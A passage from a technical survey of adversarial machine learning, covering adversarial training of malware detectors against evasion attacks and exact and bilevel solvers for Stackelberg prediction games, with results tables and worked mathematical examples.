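| Several features | 8.2 | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| One feature | 9.1 | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse | 4.3 | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

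Every network did well against the attack it trained on, and most did badly against at least one other attack. Random rounding worked best, probably because the network trained on about four times as many different malicious feature lists as it did in ordinary training. When there was no attack, random rounding lowered accuracy only slightly, from 91.9% with ordinary training to 91.3%, but it raised the false alarm rate from 8.2% to 11.8%, an increase few users would tolerate.

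Besides using adversarial training, a learner facing an attacker who can only add features can require that the malware score never falls when a feature is added. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds such detectors from a preprocessing step and a function that only increases. The drawback is that these detectors cannot lower a program's score for having a harmless-looking feature. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compares four defences, of which only adversarial training did not do worse on malware than on images.

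### From feature lists to real files

The attackers in the 2018 tests changed lists of features rather than actual files, like the attacker in the 2016 PDF test of randomised games. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues asked whether training a detector against such attackers protects it from someone who alters the files themselves.

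Tong and colleagues describe the problem as a Stackelberg game with the learner as leader. In feature space, the attacker minimises the detector's score plus λ times the squared distance from the original. This is the attacker with linear loss from the 2011 Stackelberg game. Here, however, the score is not linear and most of the detectors have yes-or-no features, so there is no formula for the attacker's reply. Tong and colleagues find it by local search, add the altered feature lists to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

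The tests covered four detectors of malicious PDF files, all support vector machines with non-linear kernels. SL2013 and Hidost classify a file by how its internal objects refer to one another. Two versions of PDFRate use the file's content and details such as its size. The real attack, EvadeML, alters files and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still do harm. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious test files for which this attack failed.

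| Detector | No hardening | Feature-space attack | Feature-space attack, conserved features fixed | EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Feature-space training was enough for the content-based detectors, one of which needed no hardening. After the same training, about a third of the files could still evade the structure-based detectors.

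Tong and colleagues closed most of that gap with conserved features, which cannot be changed individually without breaking the malicious function. They found 8 among SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 among Hidost's 961, and barred the simulated attacker from changing them. This made the detector stronger, probably because an unrestricted attacker removes features that real malware has to keep, which teaches the learner not to rely on them. When Tong and colleagues instead used ordinary statistical selection to pick eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved.

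Training on the real attack gave good protection against that attack but not reliably against others. Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML stopped none of the attacks from MalGAN, which uses neural networks, while those trained with conserved features stopped all of them. MalGAN also produced only feature lists, which weakens this comparison, but an attack on real files that exploited a flaw in PDFRate gave a similar result. The real-valued version stopped about 30% of these files after training on EvadeML and 100% after feature-space training.

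Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found no such benefit for Windows malware. Their random forest detector caught 76.25% of the files altered by a real attack. Retraining on 1,500 examples of that attack raised this to 95.24%. Retraining on examples from projected gradient ascent, the usual feature-space attack, raised it only to 76.83%, and two other feature-space attacks lowered it slightly. Using 6,000 examples instead of 1,500 made no difference. Feature-space attacks are still tempting because producing a feature list took 0.002 seconds, while producing a real altered file took 45 seconds.

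The gradient examples that failed to help in the malware test all broke the known constraints on Windows files. In a second test, on network traffic from hijacked computers, none of the gradient examples met the constraints either, yet training on them stopped every realistic attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by the direction in which the attacks moved the features. In the traffic data, the gradient and realistic attacks moved them in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine between 0.88 and 0.97. For malware the cosine was 0.39. One of the feature-space attacks on malware met all the constraints and still did not help, so a simulated attacker has to make changes similar to the real one's, and meeting the same constraints is not enough.

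### Training on a fixed attack, 2025–2026

A learner can generate altered files once, against an existing detector, and retrain on them. This takes little computation, but the training data doesn't include the attacker's response to the new detector. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) applies the method to malicious software packages. The best detector caught 95.27% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 24% of disguised ones. Adding some altered packages to the training data improved the detector, but adding all of them made it worse, so the final version used 20% of them.

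Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, compared fixed real-file attacks with feature-space attacks the learner recomputed at every training step. They used Windows malware from March to December 2024. Each month, the learner updated its detector with 500 newly labelled files and tested it on the next month's malware, with thresholds set for false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The detector treats a file as an image, and the feature-space attacker can change every pixel slightly, even if no working program matches the result. The real-file attacker sees only the detector's score. The table gives percentages averaged over five months and the three thresholds, using the stronger of two feature-space attacks.

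| Trained on | Feature-space attack succeeds | Real-file attack succeeds | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| Feature-space attack, small changes | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| Feature-space attack, larger changes | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 |
| Real-file attack, new malware | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| Real-file attack, old and new malware | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

Neither kind of training protected against the other kind of attack. The drop from 12.9% to 10.2% is well within the variation between months. Training against a fixed attack on real files therefore protected better against attacks on real files than training against an adapting attack in the wrong space. Attacking only the new malware was also the better trade-off, because including the old malware cut the detection rate by more than half and increased the time per update from less than one hour to 18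 hours.

These success rates cover only malware that all nine detectors had caught before the attack, which is the easiest malware to catch. The undefended detector missed about 30% of new malware that nobody had altered for the test, so ordinary change in malware harmed detection more than the real-file attack did.

### Training against an attacker who adapts, 2026

In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026), Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues have an attacker and a learner take turns. The attacker alters malware to evade the current detector, and the learner retrains on the original files and all the altered ones so far. This repeats until the attacker finds almost no new evasions. Training on the old attacks as well makes the players less likely to fall into the kind of cycle that Dalvi and colleagues saw in 2004. The table gives the percentage of malicious files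 that evaded a random forest, for three families of Windows malware.

| Family | No training on attacks | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Strab | 77.36 | 45.28 | 1.89 |
| DCRat | 96.00 | 90.00 | 0 |

One round hardly helped against DCRat. The attacker produced a full batch of 155 evading files three times in a row before running out. For Strab, the batches were 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1, so a large batch could still follow a small one.

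The study is small, with 250 malicious and 250 harmless files per family, and the rates imply that only about 50 malicious files per family were used for testing. The 1.89% for Strab corresponds to a single file, and zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Jurečková and colleagues report precision rather than false-positive rates. Precision was 100% for two families and 98% for Strab, or about one false alarm. The harmless files come from a 2018 data set, and the researchers chose the three families because the attack had worked well on them.

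They call the result an approximate Nash equilibrium, but the evidence supports this only for one attack program with a limited search, which they used in both training and testing. They also state the learner's problem as a bilevel program, but repeated retraining leads at most to a stable model, which may not be the best one for a leader.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, ran a much larger test and included an attacker that the learner had not trained against. They used seven detectors and 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% malicious. Over 15 rounds, a new attacker learned by trial and error to evade the current detector, and the learner added the apps that succeeded to the training data. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a greedy attacker, which always picks the change that lowers the detector's score most. Both attackers had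 full access to the detector. The table gives their average success rates in per cent on malware from the two years after training.

| Detector trained against | Learning attacker | Greedy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Learning attacker | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| Greedy attacker | 62.4 | 35.6 |

On average, training against the learning attacker protected detectors better than training against the greedy one, even from greedy attacks. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the learning attacker's attacks, which fits the 2018 result for random rounding. Much of the difference in the last column comes from one linear support vector machine, on which greedy training had no effect. Without that detector, the averages are about 17% and 25%. Despite the better average protection, the greedy attacker still beat one detector trained against the learning attacker 51% of the time.

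McFadden and colleagues report the F-measure instead of a false-positive rate. Training against the learning attacker lowered it from 0.80 to 0.75 in the first month after training, but raised it from 0.27 to 0.30 over three years. Both three-year figures are poor because the detectors were not trained on newer apps. Monthly updates with 400 newly labelled apps raised the F-measure of the ordinary detectors to 0.50, but an attacker with a fixed strategy still succeeded 98% of the time. Updating the hardened detectors in the same way raised that attacker's success rate to 19%. When each update included a round of adversarial training, the success rate was 0.6% and the F-measure was 0.49.

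The protection depended heavily on which changes the attacker could make. In another test, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors against an attacker limited to half of the available changes. The learning attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half. Its success rate rose to 91.3% as they restored the other half in steps.

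## The least-squares game and its exact solution, 2020–2026

In the malware experiments, both the attacks and the defences came from searches that could miss the best choice. Finding the learner's best commitment in a Stackelberg game is NP-hard in general, but a computer can find it exactly in one version, the least-squares game from the one-input example, with any number of inputs and features. *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* gave the first exact method in 2020, and later methods run thousands of times faster.

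### The attacker's reply

As before, y is the true value of an input x, and z is the prediction that the attacker wants. For a given w, the attacker minimises

(w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to x̂ to zero gives

(w·x̂ − z)w + γ(x̂ − x) = 0,

so the attacker moves x only along w, as in Brückner and Scheffer's game of 2011. Taking the product of this equation with w leaves a single unknown, the prediction w·x̂. Solving for it gives

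w·x̂ = (w·x + αz)/(1 + α), with α = ‖w‖²/γ.

Unlike with the logistic loss, the attacker's move has a formula here, and α is the same for every input. The learner's problem no longer mentions the attacker:

minimise over w: Σᵢ ((w·xᵢ + αzᵢ)/(1 + α) − yᵢ)².

This is a fractional problem, since the numerator and denominator both depend on w, and it is not convex. For example, suppose γ = 4 and there are two inputs with one feature each. The first has x = 0.5, y = 0.1 and z = 0, and the second has x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2. The learner's lowest possible loss is 0.16, at w = 2. At w = −2 the loss is 0.36, but every nearby weight gives a higher loss, so a search that starts at w = −4 and only moves downhill ends at −2.

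### One semidefinite program instead of thirty

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding get around the fraction by guessing the answer. Let q be a guess at the lowest possible loss. The guess is too high if some w satisfies

‖Xw + αz − (1 + α)y‖² < q(1 + α)²,

where the rows of the matrix X are the inputs and y and z are the lists of all yᵢ and zᵢ. The true answer lies between 0 and Σyᵢ², the loss at w = 0. The method tests the midpoint of this range, keeps the half that contains the answer, and repeats. It reaches an accuracy of ε after at most log₂(2Σyᵢ²/ε) tests.

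Each test is still a non-convex problem. Bishop and colleagues treat α as a separate variable and tie it to w by the constraint ‖w‖² = γα, which makes everything in the test quadratic. They then use the S-lemma, which says that if f and h are quadratic, and h has some curvature and takes both positive and negative values, then f is non-negative wherever h is zero exactly when some number λ makes f + λh non-negative everywhere. A quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when a matrix M of its coefficients is positive semidefinite, meaning that uᵀMu ≥ 0 for every vector u. Finding λ is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a matrix is constrained to be positive semidefinite.

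In the tests that Wang and colleagues ran in 2021, bisection had to solve about 30 of these programs for each data set. They found that one is enough. The guess q enters the matrix linearly, just as λ does, so the solver can choose both at once. It maximises μ subject to

‖Xw + αz − (1 + α)y‖² − μ(1 + α)² + λ(‖w‖²/γ − α) ≥ 0 for all w and α.

In the one-input game at γ = 1, the solution is μ = ¼ and λ = 1, and one can check it by hand. The left-hand side becomes

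(w − 1 − α)² − ¼(1 + α)² + (w² − α) = 2(w − ½(1 + α))² + ¼(α − 1)².

The right-hand side is never negative because it is a sum of squares. For any actual choice of w, α equals w² and the last term on the left is zero, so the learner's loss is at least ¼. Both squares are zero only at w = α = 1, so w = 1 is the only weight that achieves this loss.

Wang and colleagues then made the single program much smaller. The matrix in its constraint has two more rows than there are features. They rotate the coordinates so that this matrix is zero except on the diagonal and in the last row and column. The constraint then splits into many small ones, each involving only a few numbers. The result is a second-order cone program, and each step of its solver takes work proportional to the number of features instead of its cube.

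On 1,000 artificial inputs with 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds, and the cone program 0.371 seconds. Wang and colleagues report that the cone program was more than 20,000 times faster than bisection. But its timing leaves out the rotation, which requires a spectral decomposition (a calculation of all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a large matrix) and took another 0.405 seconds. With the rotation included, the cone program was about 9,700 times faster.

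### Least squares on a sphere

The decomposition becomes the main expense as the number of features grows. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoid it with a change of variables:

w̃ = 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

Since ‖w‖² = γα, the new variables satisfy

‖w̃‖² + α̃² = (4α + (α − 1)²)/(α + 1)² = 1.

Every choice of weights thus corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1. This correspondence is the stereographic projection, which mapmakers use to draw a globe on a flat sheet. Zero weights lie at the south pole, where α̃ = −1, and larger weights lie farther north. The formula w = √γ w̃/(1 − α̃) recovers the weights from any point except the north pole.

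The change of variables removes the fraction. Because α/(1 + α) equals ½(1 + α̃), the prediction after the attack is

½√γ w̃·x + ½(1 + α̃)z,

which is linear in w̃ and α̃. The learner's problem becomes ordinary least squares with one constraint:

minimise ‖½√γ Xw̃ + ½α̃z − (y − ½z)‖² subject to ‖w̃‖² + α̃² = 1.

In the one-input game at γ = 1, the new objective is (½w̃ − 1)². On the unit circle, w̃ is at most 1, so the minimum is at w̃ = 1 and α̃ = 0, where the loss is ¼. Converting back gives w = 1/(1 − 0) = 1, the same answer as before.

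The north pole stands for infinitely large weights, so Wang and colleagues have to assume that the original game has a solution. It has none when the attacker wants the correct predictions (z = y) and no linear model fits the data perfectly, because the learner can then always reduce its loss by making the weights larger. Larger weights let the attacker shift a prediction with a smaller change to the data, and here every shift is towards the correct value.

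A sphere is not a convex set, so a solver needs some way of recognising the global minimum. Let r be the list (w̃, α̃), and write the objective as rᵀHr + 2g·r plus a constant. A point r on the sphere is stationary, meaning that small moves along the sphere don't change the loss to first order, if some number λ satisfies

(H + λI)r = −g,

where I is the identity matrix. It is a global minimum exactly when H + λI is also positive semidefinite. That this is sufficient is easy to see. Adding λ(‖r‖² − 1) to the objective changes nothing on the sphere, and if H + λI is positive semidefinite, the sum is convex and r is its lowest point anywhere.

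Wang and colleagues recommend finding this point with a Krylov method, which starts from g and multiplies repeatedly by H to produce the vectors g, Hg, H²g and so on. After k multiplications, it finds the best point on the sphere that is a combination of these vectors, which is a small problem even if there are many features. Each multiplication by H takes only two passes through the non-zero entries of the data. In a variant that slightly perturbs g at random, the gap to the lowest loss shrinks like 1/k², apart from logarithmic factors. Getting within ε of the lowest loss therefore takes about 1/√ε multiplications, and the total work is about N/√ε for N non-zero entries.

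The gap shrinks even faster, at an exponential rate, if H + λI has no zero eigenvalue at the solution. Wang and colleagues checked a condition that guarantees this, and it held for all their data. On an artificial dataset with 15,000 inputs, 30,000 features and one entry in 10,000 non-zero, the cone program took 991 seconds, including 912 for the spectral decomposition, while the Krylov solver took 0.037 seconds. A second solver, which applies Newton's method along the surface of the sphere, took about 2.2 seconds and isn't guaranteed to find the global minimum.

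### How close the solution comes to the true weights

These methods find the weights that do best on the training data. *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation* (Li and Liu, 2024) examines whether those weights approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. The paper assumes that there are true weights w₀ and that the attacker responded to them. Each yᵢ is the prediction of w₀ on the altered input, plus normal noise with variance σ². The features and the attacker's targets are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

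Li and Liu first replace α̃, a nonlinear function of w̃, with a linear approximation near the true solution, which leaves a least-squares problem without the sphere constraint. They rewrite that problem as minimizing over one vector and maximizing over another. A theorem about such problems with Gaussian random matrices then lets them replace the whole data matrix with two random vectors. They conclude that the distance between the estimated and true weights converges to zero in probability.

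They state this for a number of features that grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but the conclusion does not follow in that case. The approximate problem is an ordinary regression with noise of variance 4σ²/γ, and there is an exact formula for its error. With half as many features as inputs, the expected squared error in w̃ stays close to 4σ²/γ however large the sample becomes, because every two new inputs add one more weight to estimate. If the number of features stays fixed, the error goes to zero as the sample grows.

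The assumption about y is also strange for this game. It makes the true value depend on the attack, but a patient's medical bills don't depend on what the patient told the insurer.

### Splitting the problem in two

Wei and colleagues solve the problem on the sphere by a splitting method, which keeps two copies of the solution. The copy r tries to lower the loss and may leave the sphere, while the copy s always stays on it. A third vector, v, adds up the differences between them and pulls them together. Each round has three steps:

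1. Set r to the solution of (H + ½ρI)r = −g + ½ρ(s + v).
2. Set s to r − v, rescaled to length 1.
3. Add s − r to v.

The number ρ controls how strongly the method penalises a difference between the copies. The matrix in step 1 never changes, so Wei and colleagues use a Cholesky factorisation to split it once into two triangular matrices. Each round then only requires solving two triangular systems, which is quick.

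They compared this method with the cone program and the Krylov solver on artificial data. The table gives times in seconds for 30,000 features. Density is the share of nonzero entries.

| Inputs | Density | Cone program | Krylov | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.0001 | 342 | 1.35 | 0.68 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 433 | 1.69 | 2.01 |
| 90,000 | 0.0001 | 490 | 2.78 | 8.97 |
| 15,000 | 0.001 | 467 | 1.05 | 26.2 |
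| 15,000 | 0.01 | 516 | 6.48 | 62.8 |

Splitting was the fastest method only in the first row of the table, with 10,000 features and 5,000 inputs at the lowest density, where it took 0.085 seconds against 0.65 for the Krylov solver. The inputs in that row have only three non-zero features each on average, far fewer than the number of different words in an ordinary email. Splitting was probably slower in the other rows because it has to factorise the matrix H, which generally has a non-zero entry for every pair of features that occur together in some input. More inputs or denser inputs mean more such pairs, so the factorisation takes longer. The Krylov solver never has to build H.

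Even the result in the first row depends on how well the Krylov solver was running. In 2022 it took 0.037 seconds on a problem of the same size and density, 36 times faster than in the 2026 test and 18 times faster than splitting. The newer computer solved the cone program in about a third of the earlier time, so slow hardware does not explain the difference. In the 2026 test, the Krylov solver also took longer at a density of 0.0001 than at 0.001, where the data have ten times as many non-zero entries. Most of its 1.35 seconds therefore probably went on something other than multiplying by the data, such as fixed overheads or a stricter stopping rule.

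### Testing the claim of global optimality

Wei and colleagues write that any point their method converges to is globally optimal. However, they prove only that it converges to a stationary point, and a stationary point can have the worst objective value on the sphere.

The one-input game at γ = 1 has two stationary points, w̃ = 1 and w̃ = −1, both with α̃ = 0. H is the diagonal matrix with entries ¼ and 0, and g is (−½, 0). At w̃ = 1, λ is ¼ and H + λI has diagonal entries ½ and ¼, so this point is the global minimum. At w̃ = −1, λ is −¾ and H + λI has diagonal entries −½ and −¾. This point corresponds to w = −1, where the prediction after the attack is −0.5 when the truth is 1. The loss there is 2.25, the highest any weight can produce.

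If the splitting method starts at w̃ = −1 with v = 0 and ρ = 2, it stays there. This would rarely matter in practice, because the point is unstable. A tiny error in α̃ grows about fourfold in each round, so the method moves away from the point.

A local minimum is a more serious problem, because the method can converge to it. In the earlier two-input game, w = −2 is a local minimum. Starting from w = −4, again with v = 0 and ρ = 2, the first three rounds give w̃ = −0.894, −0.972 and −0.994. These values are approaching w̃ = −1, which corresponds to w = −2 and has a loss of 0.36 instead of the optimal 0.16. If ρ is below 0.4, the method cannot converge in this game, because a round that starts at any stationary point moves away from it. The convergence result covers every positive ρ, although Wei and colleagues later remark that ρ must be large enough.

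The error lies in the argument from duality. Wei and colleagues argue that their split problem has the same value as its dual, a related maximisation problem whose value can never exceed the true minimum. They set derivatives to zero and accept a λ of either sign, but if λ is negative, the expression they are minimising over s has no minimum. The dual of the split problem in effect allows points inside the sphere as well as on it. In the two-input game its value is 0, which the learner could reach only at w̃ = 0.2 and α̃ = 0, well inside the sphere. The S-lemma shows that duality does hold for the problem before the split, but even there a stationary point need not be a global minimum.

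In their experiments the method did find the optimum. Its loss was within 0.01% of the cone program's on the wine, housing and insurance data, and on the wine data it converged to the same value for every ρ they plotted. Once the method has settled, a user can check the answer by computing λ = −r·(Hr + g) and using one more matrix calculation to test whether H + λI is positive semidefinite. If it isn't, the user can restart from another point or switch to the Krylov solver.

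### Insurance, wine, housing and blogs

The real data in these four solver papers are 1,338 insurance records, 1,599 red wines, 372 residential buildings and 52,397 blog posts, with 7 to 281 features. None of the data are about spam or malware, and the researchers simulated the attacker in every case.

In the insurance test, Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding predict a customer's medical costs from details such as age, body mass index and smoking. Each customer wants a prediction that is $100 too low, or $300 too low in a harsher version. They compare their exact method with ridge regression, which penalises large weights and does not model the customer's goal, and with a local search on the 2011 formulation. The exact method had the lowest error at every γ they tried. On average, it was at least $45 more accurate than ridge regression in the $100 version when γ was above 0.4, and at least $120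 more accurate in the $300 version when γ was above 0.5.

But this attacker gives away the answer. If every customer wants the true cost minus c, the error after the attack is

w·x̂ᵢ − yᵢ = (w·xᵢ − yᵢ − αc)/(1 + α).

As the weights grow, α grows, and the error approaches −c for everyone, however badly the model fits the original data. At α = 99, an original error of $5,000 adds only $50 to the final error. The learner can choose large weights and let the customers adjust their records until the prediction is close to what they want, which is about $100 from the truth. Real customers don't know their future medical costs to the dollar. If they did, an insurer who knew about the $100 could add it back. The housing test has the same flaw, because the sellers want the true price plus a fixed amount.

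The wine test is better. Producers want a quality score of at least 6, or at least 8 in a harsher version. There, every wine rated 8 or lower has the same target, so the target reveals almost nothing about the true score. In 2021, Wang and colleagues found that the exact solvers had the lowest average squared error in both versions, ahead of ridge regression and the local search. So the benefit of modelling the attacker's goal does not depend entirely on targets that reveal the true score.

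### What the exact solution leaves out

Squared losses suit the prediction of numbers, but they model spam filtering badly. A real spammer who wants a score of −1 would leave alone a message that already scores −3, but the spammer in this game would raise its score towards −1, reaching −2 if ‖w‖² = γ. Likewise, the learner's loss penalises a filter for giving spam a score of 3 instead of 1. The hinge and logistic losses avoid this fault, but they do not lead to the ratio of quadratic functions that the exact methods need.

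The method also depends on a linear model. With a neural network, the attacker's best response has no closed-form solution, and neither the S-lemma nor the spherical reformulation can be used. A referee of *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* said that the analysis does not extend directly beyond linear regression, and the meta-review called the setting "fairly narrow".

The exact solution may not apply after even small changes to the linear game. If the modification cost differs between attackers, each input has its own α, and a single sphere cannot represent them all. A regulariser on the learner's weights would add a term proportional to (1 + α̃)/(1 − α̃), which is not quadratic. The game therefore omits one, so the learner has no separate protection against overfitting a small sample.

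The altered inputs have no limits either. In the insurance data, a customer may report a negative age or being 40% a smoker, as long as the gain exceeds the squared-distance penalty. With limits on x̂, the adversary's reply would again have the kinks that Brückner and Scheffer wanted to avoid in 2011. Bishop and colleagues leave other measures of distance to future work.

The list z may be the hardest requirement to meet in practice. The learner needs unaltered training data, along with the prediction that each data supplier would have liked. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a learner could obtain the unaltered data by paying to verify a small sample. Verification can establish someone's age or smoking habits, but not the prediction they wanted, and Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the learner often cannot know this in advance. They propose a version in which the learner starts with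 beliefs about what suppliers want and updates those beliefs as data arrive. The three later solvers all still take z as given.

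## Bilevel methods and attackers with several best replies, 2019–2026

The exact solvers for the least-squares game work because the attacker's reply has a formula. With most other losses, or with limits on the altered data, there is no formula, so the learner can only compute the reply numerically for one w at a time. To improve w, the learner also needs to know how the reply changes with w. General methods for bilevel programs can compute this change, but most assume that the attacker has only one best reply.

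### Optimality conditions in place of the attacker

At a best reply in an unrestricted feature space, the slope of the attacker's cost is zero. The learner can impose this condition as a constraint and drop the attacker's problem. In the one-input game at γ = 1, the program becomes

minimise (w·x̂ − 1)² over w and x̂, subject to w²x̂ + x̂ − 1 = 0.

Its solution is w = 1 and x̂ = 1/2, as before. If x̂ has limits, each limit adds a multiplier, and either the multiplier is zero or x̂ is at the limit. These either-or conditions cause the kinks that Brückner and Scheffer avoided in 2011 by dropping the limits, which also made the reply unique.

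The replacement is exact only if the attacker's problem is convex. For instance, an attacker with the cost (x̂² − 1)² has best replies at −1 and 1, but the slope of the cost is also zero at 0, the peak between them. Because x̂ is now a variable in the learner's program along with w, a solver may return that peak if it gives the learner a low loss. The program also has an unknown for every number the attacker may change.

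### The derivative of the best reply

A second method keeps the two problems apart. The learner computes the reply to the current w, works out how the reply would move, and takes a gradient step. As w changes, the slope of J_A in x̂ has to stay at zero. Differentiating that condition gives the formula of the implicit function theorem:

dx̂/dw = −(∂²J_A/∂x̂²)⁻¹ ∂²J_A/∂x̂∂w.

The full slope of the learner's cost is then

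dJ_L/dw = ∂J_L/∂w + (∂J_L/∂x̂)(dx̂/dw).

In the one-input game with γ = 1 and w = 2, the attacker replies with x̂ = 0.2 and the learner's loss is 0.36. The attacker's objective has second derivative 2w² + 2 = 10 in x̂ and mixed derivative 4wx̂ = 1.6, so dx̂/dw = −1.6/10 = −0.16. The learner's loss has partial derivatives −0.24 in w and −2.4 in x̂. Its total derivative in w, which includes the change in the attacker's reply, is −0.24 + (−2.4)(−0.16) = 0.144.

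A learner who held the input fixed would use only the −0.24 and raise the weight. With a step size of 1, w would become 2.24, and the loss after the attacker's new reply would be 0.39. Using the full slope instead lowers w to 1.856 and the loss to 0.34.

The formula requires an accurate calculation of the attacker's reply and an invertible matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's cost. If the attacker alters m numbers, this matrix has m² entries. When the cost is a sum of separate terms, one for each message, the matrix splits into one small block per message. Otherwise, solvers avoid building the matrix by computing only its products with vectors.

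### The attacker's own descent steps

Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, brought a third method to prediction games from deep learning, where researchers had used it to tune training settings. The learner simulates an attacker who takes T gradient steps,

x̂ₜ = x̂ₜ₋₁ − η ∂J_A/∂x̂,

and differentiates the final x̂ with respect to w. Each step is a simple calculation, so the chain rule applies to the whole sequence.

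The forward version updates the derivative D alongside the attack:

Dₜ = Dₜ₋₁ − η(B + H Dₜ₋₁),

where H is the attacker's second derivative and B the mixed derivative, both at the previous x̂. In the example with w = 2, let the attacker start from the original input of 1 with η = 0.05. After three steps x̂ is 0.3 and D is −0.38. After ten they are 0.201 and −0.166, close to the exact 0.2 and −0.16. Stopping early can therefore give a poor slope even when the attack itself looks nearly finished.

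The backward version runs all T steps and stores every intermediate attack. It then works back from the last step to the first, updating a single vector the same size as the attack. It takes roughly as long as T evaluations of the players' costs, however many weights the learner has, but it needs memory for T copies of the attack.

Naveiro and Ríos Insua estimate that the forward version takes m times as long, where m is the number of values the attacker can change. That estimate assumes that the computer builds all of H. Multiplying H by one column of D at a time makes the running time grow with the number of weights instead. The forward version also has to store D, which has an entry for every pair of a weight and an altered value. As they wrote it, the forward version therefore saves memory only when there are fewer weights than steps.

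Both versions assume that the attacker has a single best reply to every w and that gradient descent finds it. In the test, a wine brand predicted quality scores from 11 measurements, and a rival altered the measurements to make every wine score zero. The rival controlled about 36,000 numbers. The backward version took about 132 seconds to train and converged within 150 steps from all 20 random starting points. As the rival cared more about its target, the error of ridge regression rose, while that of the game-based model stayed almost constant. The simulated rival had exactly the cost function that the learner assumed.

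*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) presents a method that does not use the attacker's cost function. The method runs an attack program at slightly different weights and estimates the derivative from the change in the result. In the example, the replies at w = 2 and w = 2.01 are 0.2 and 0.1984, so the estimated derivative is about −0.159. One application is adversarial training for a neural network, where the players' objectives are exact opposites, so the derivative should matter only to the extent that the attack program misses the worst attack.

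### When the attacker is indifferent

All these methods have problems when several replies are equally good for the attacker. The matrix in the implicit formula is then often not invertible, because the attacker's objective doesn't change in some direction.

*Accelerated Fully First-Order Methods for Bilevel and Minimax Optimization* (2024) shows the effect of several best replies in a least-squares game on abalone data. The attacker alters labels rather than inputs and gives zero weight to half of the examples, so any labels for those examples suit it equally well. The mean squared error was 1.78 with implicit differentiation, 0.98 with differentiation through descent steps, and 0.94 with the paper's own method. Descent steps do better than implicit differentiation because they don't change a label when its slope is zero, and so always end at a definite reply. But that reply depends on the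 starting point, and the attacker may choose another.

When the attacker has several best replies, the learner has to decide which one to plan for. Suppose there are two inputs, both with x = 1 and a true value of 1, and the learner's loss is the sum of the squared errors. The first input is fixed, but the attacker can set the second's x anywhere between −0.5 and 1. The attacker's loss is the resulting prediction if that is positive and zero otherwise, so all predictions of zero or less are equally good for it.

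For a positive w, every x̂ from −0.5 to 0 is a best reply. The optimistic learner assumes x̂ = 0, which makes the loss on the second input 1 whatever w is, so it chooses w = 1 to fit the first input perfectly. The pessimistic learner assumes x̂ = −0.5 and minimises (w − 1)² + (0.5w + 1)², which gives w = 0.4.

| | Attacker plays x̂ = 0 | Attacker plays x̂ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic model, w = 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
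| Pessimistic model, w = 0.4 | 1.36 | 1.8 |

Descent from the original input stops just after the prediction reaches zero, so if the steps are small, a learner who relies on it would see roughly the optimistic reply. The program with optimality conditions is also optimistic, because its solver chooses x̂ in the learner's favor.

The optimistic problem is easier because the learner can choose w and x̂ together in one minimisation. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that the pessimistic problem has three levels: the attacker minimises its cost, an adversarial tie-break picks whichever of the attacker's best replies is worst for the learner, and the learner minimises the resulting loss.

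A pessimistic solution may not exist. Suppose the attacker minimises wx̂ and the learner minimises w² + x̂, with both numbers between −1 and 1. For any positive w, the attacker plays −1 and the learner's loss is w² − 1, so the learner wants w to be positive but as small as possible. At w = 0, every x̂ is a best reply, so the pessimistic learner must assume x̂ = 1, which gives a loss of 1. The learner's loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to −1 but never reach it. The review's existence theorem rules this out by requiring that, when w changes slightly, every old best reply has a new one close to it.

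Solvers for the pessimistic problem are recent. Guan, Sow and colleagues (2025), in *AdaProx*, found almost no earlier algorithm with a proof of convergence for the nonlinear case, and proposed a gradient method to fill that gap. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) presents methods without nested loops, which don't have to solve the attacker's problem afresh at every step. Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single–level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, argue that pessimistic programs need not be harder than optimistic ones. They also give the first conditions guaranteeing that a point found by a solver is a local optimum.

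### Generated spam, 2024

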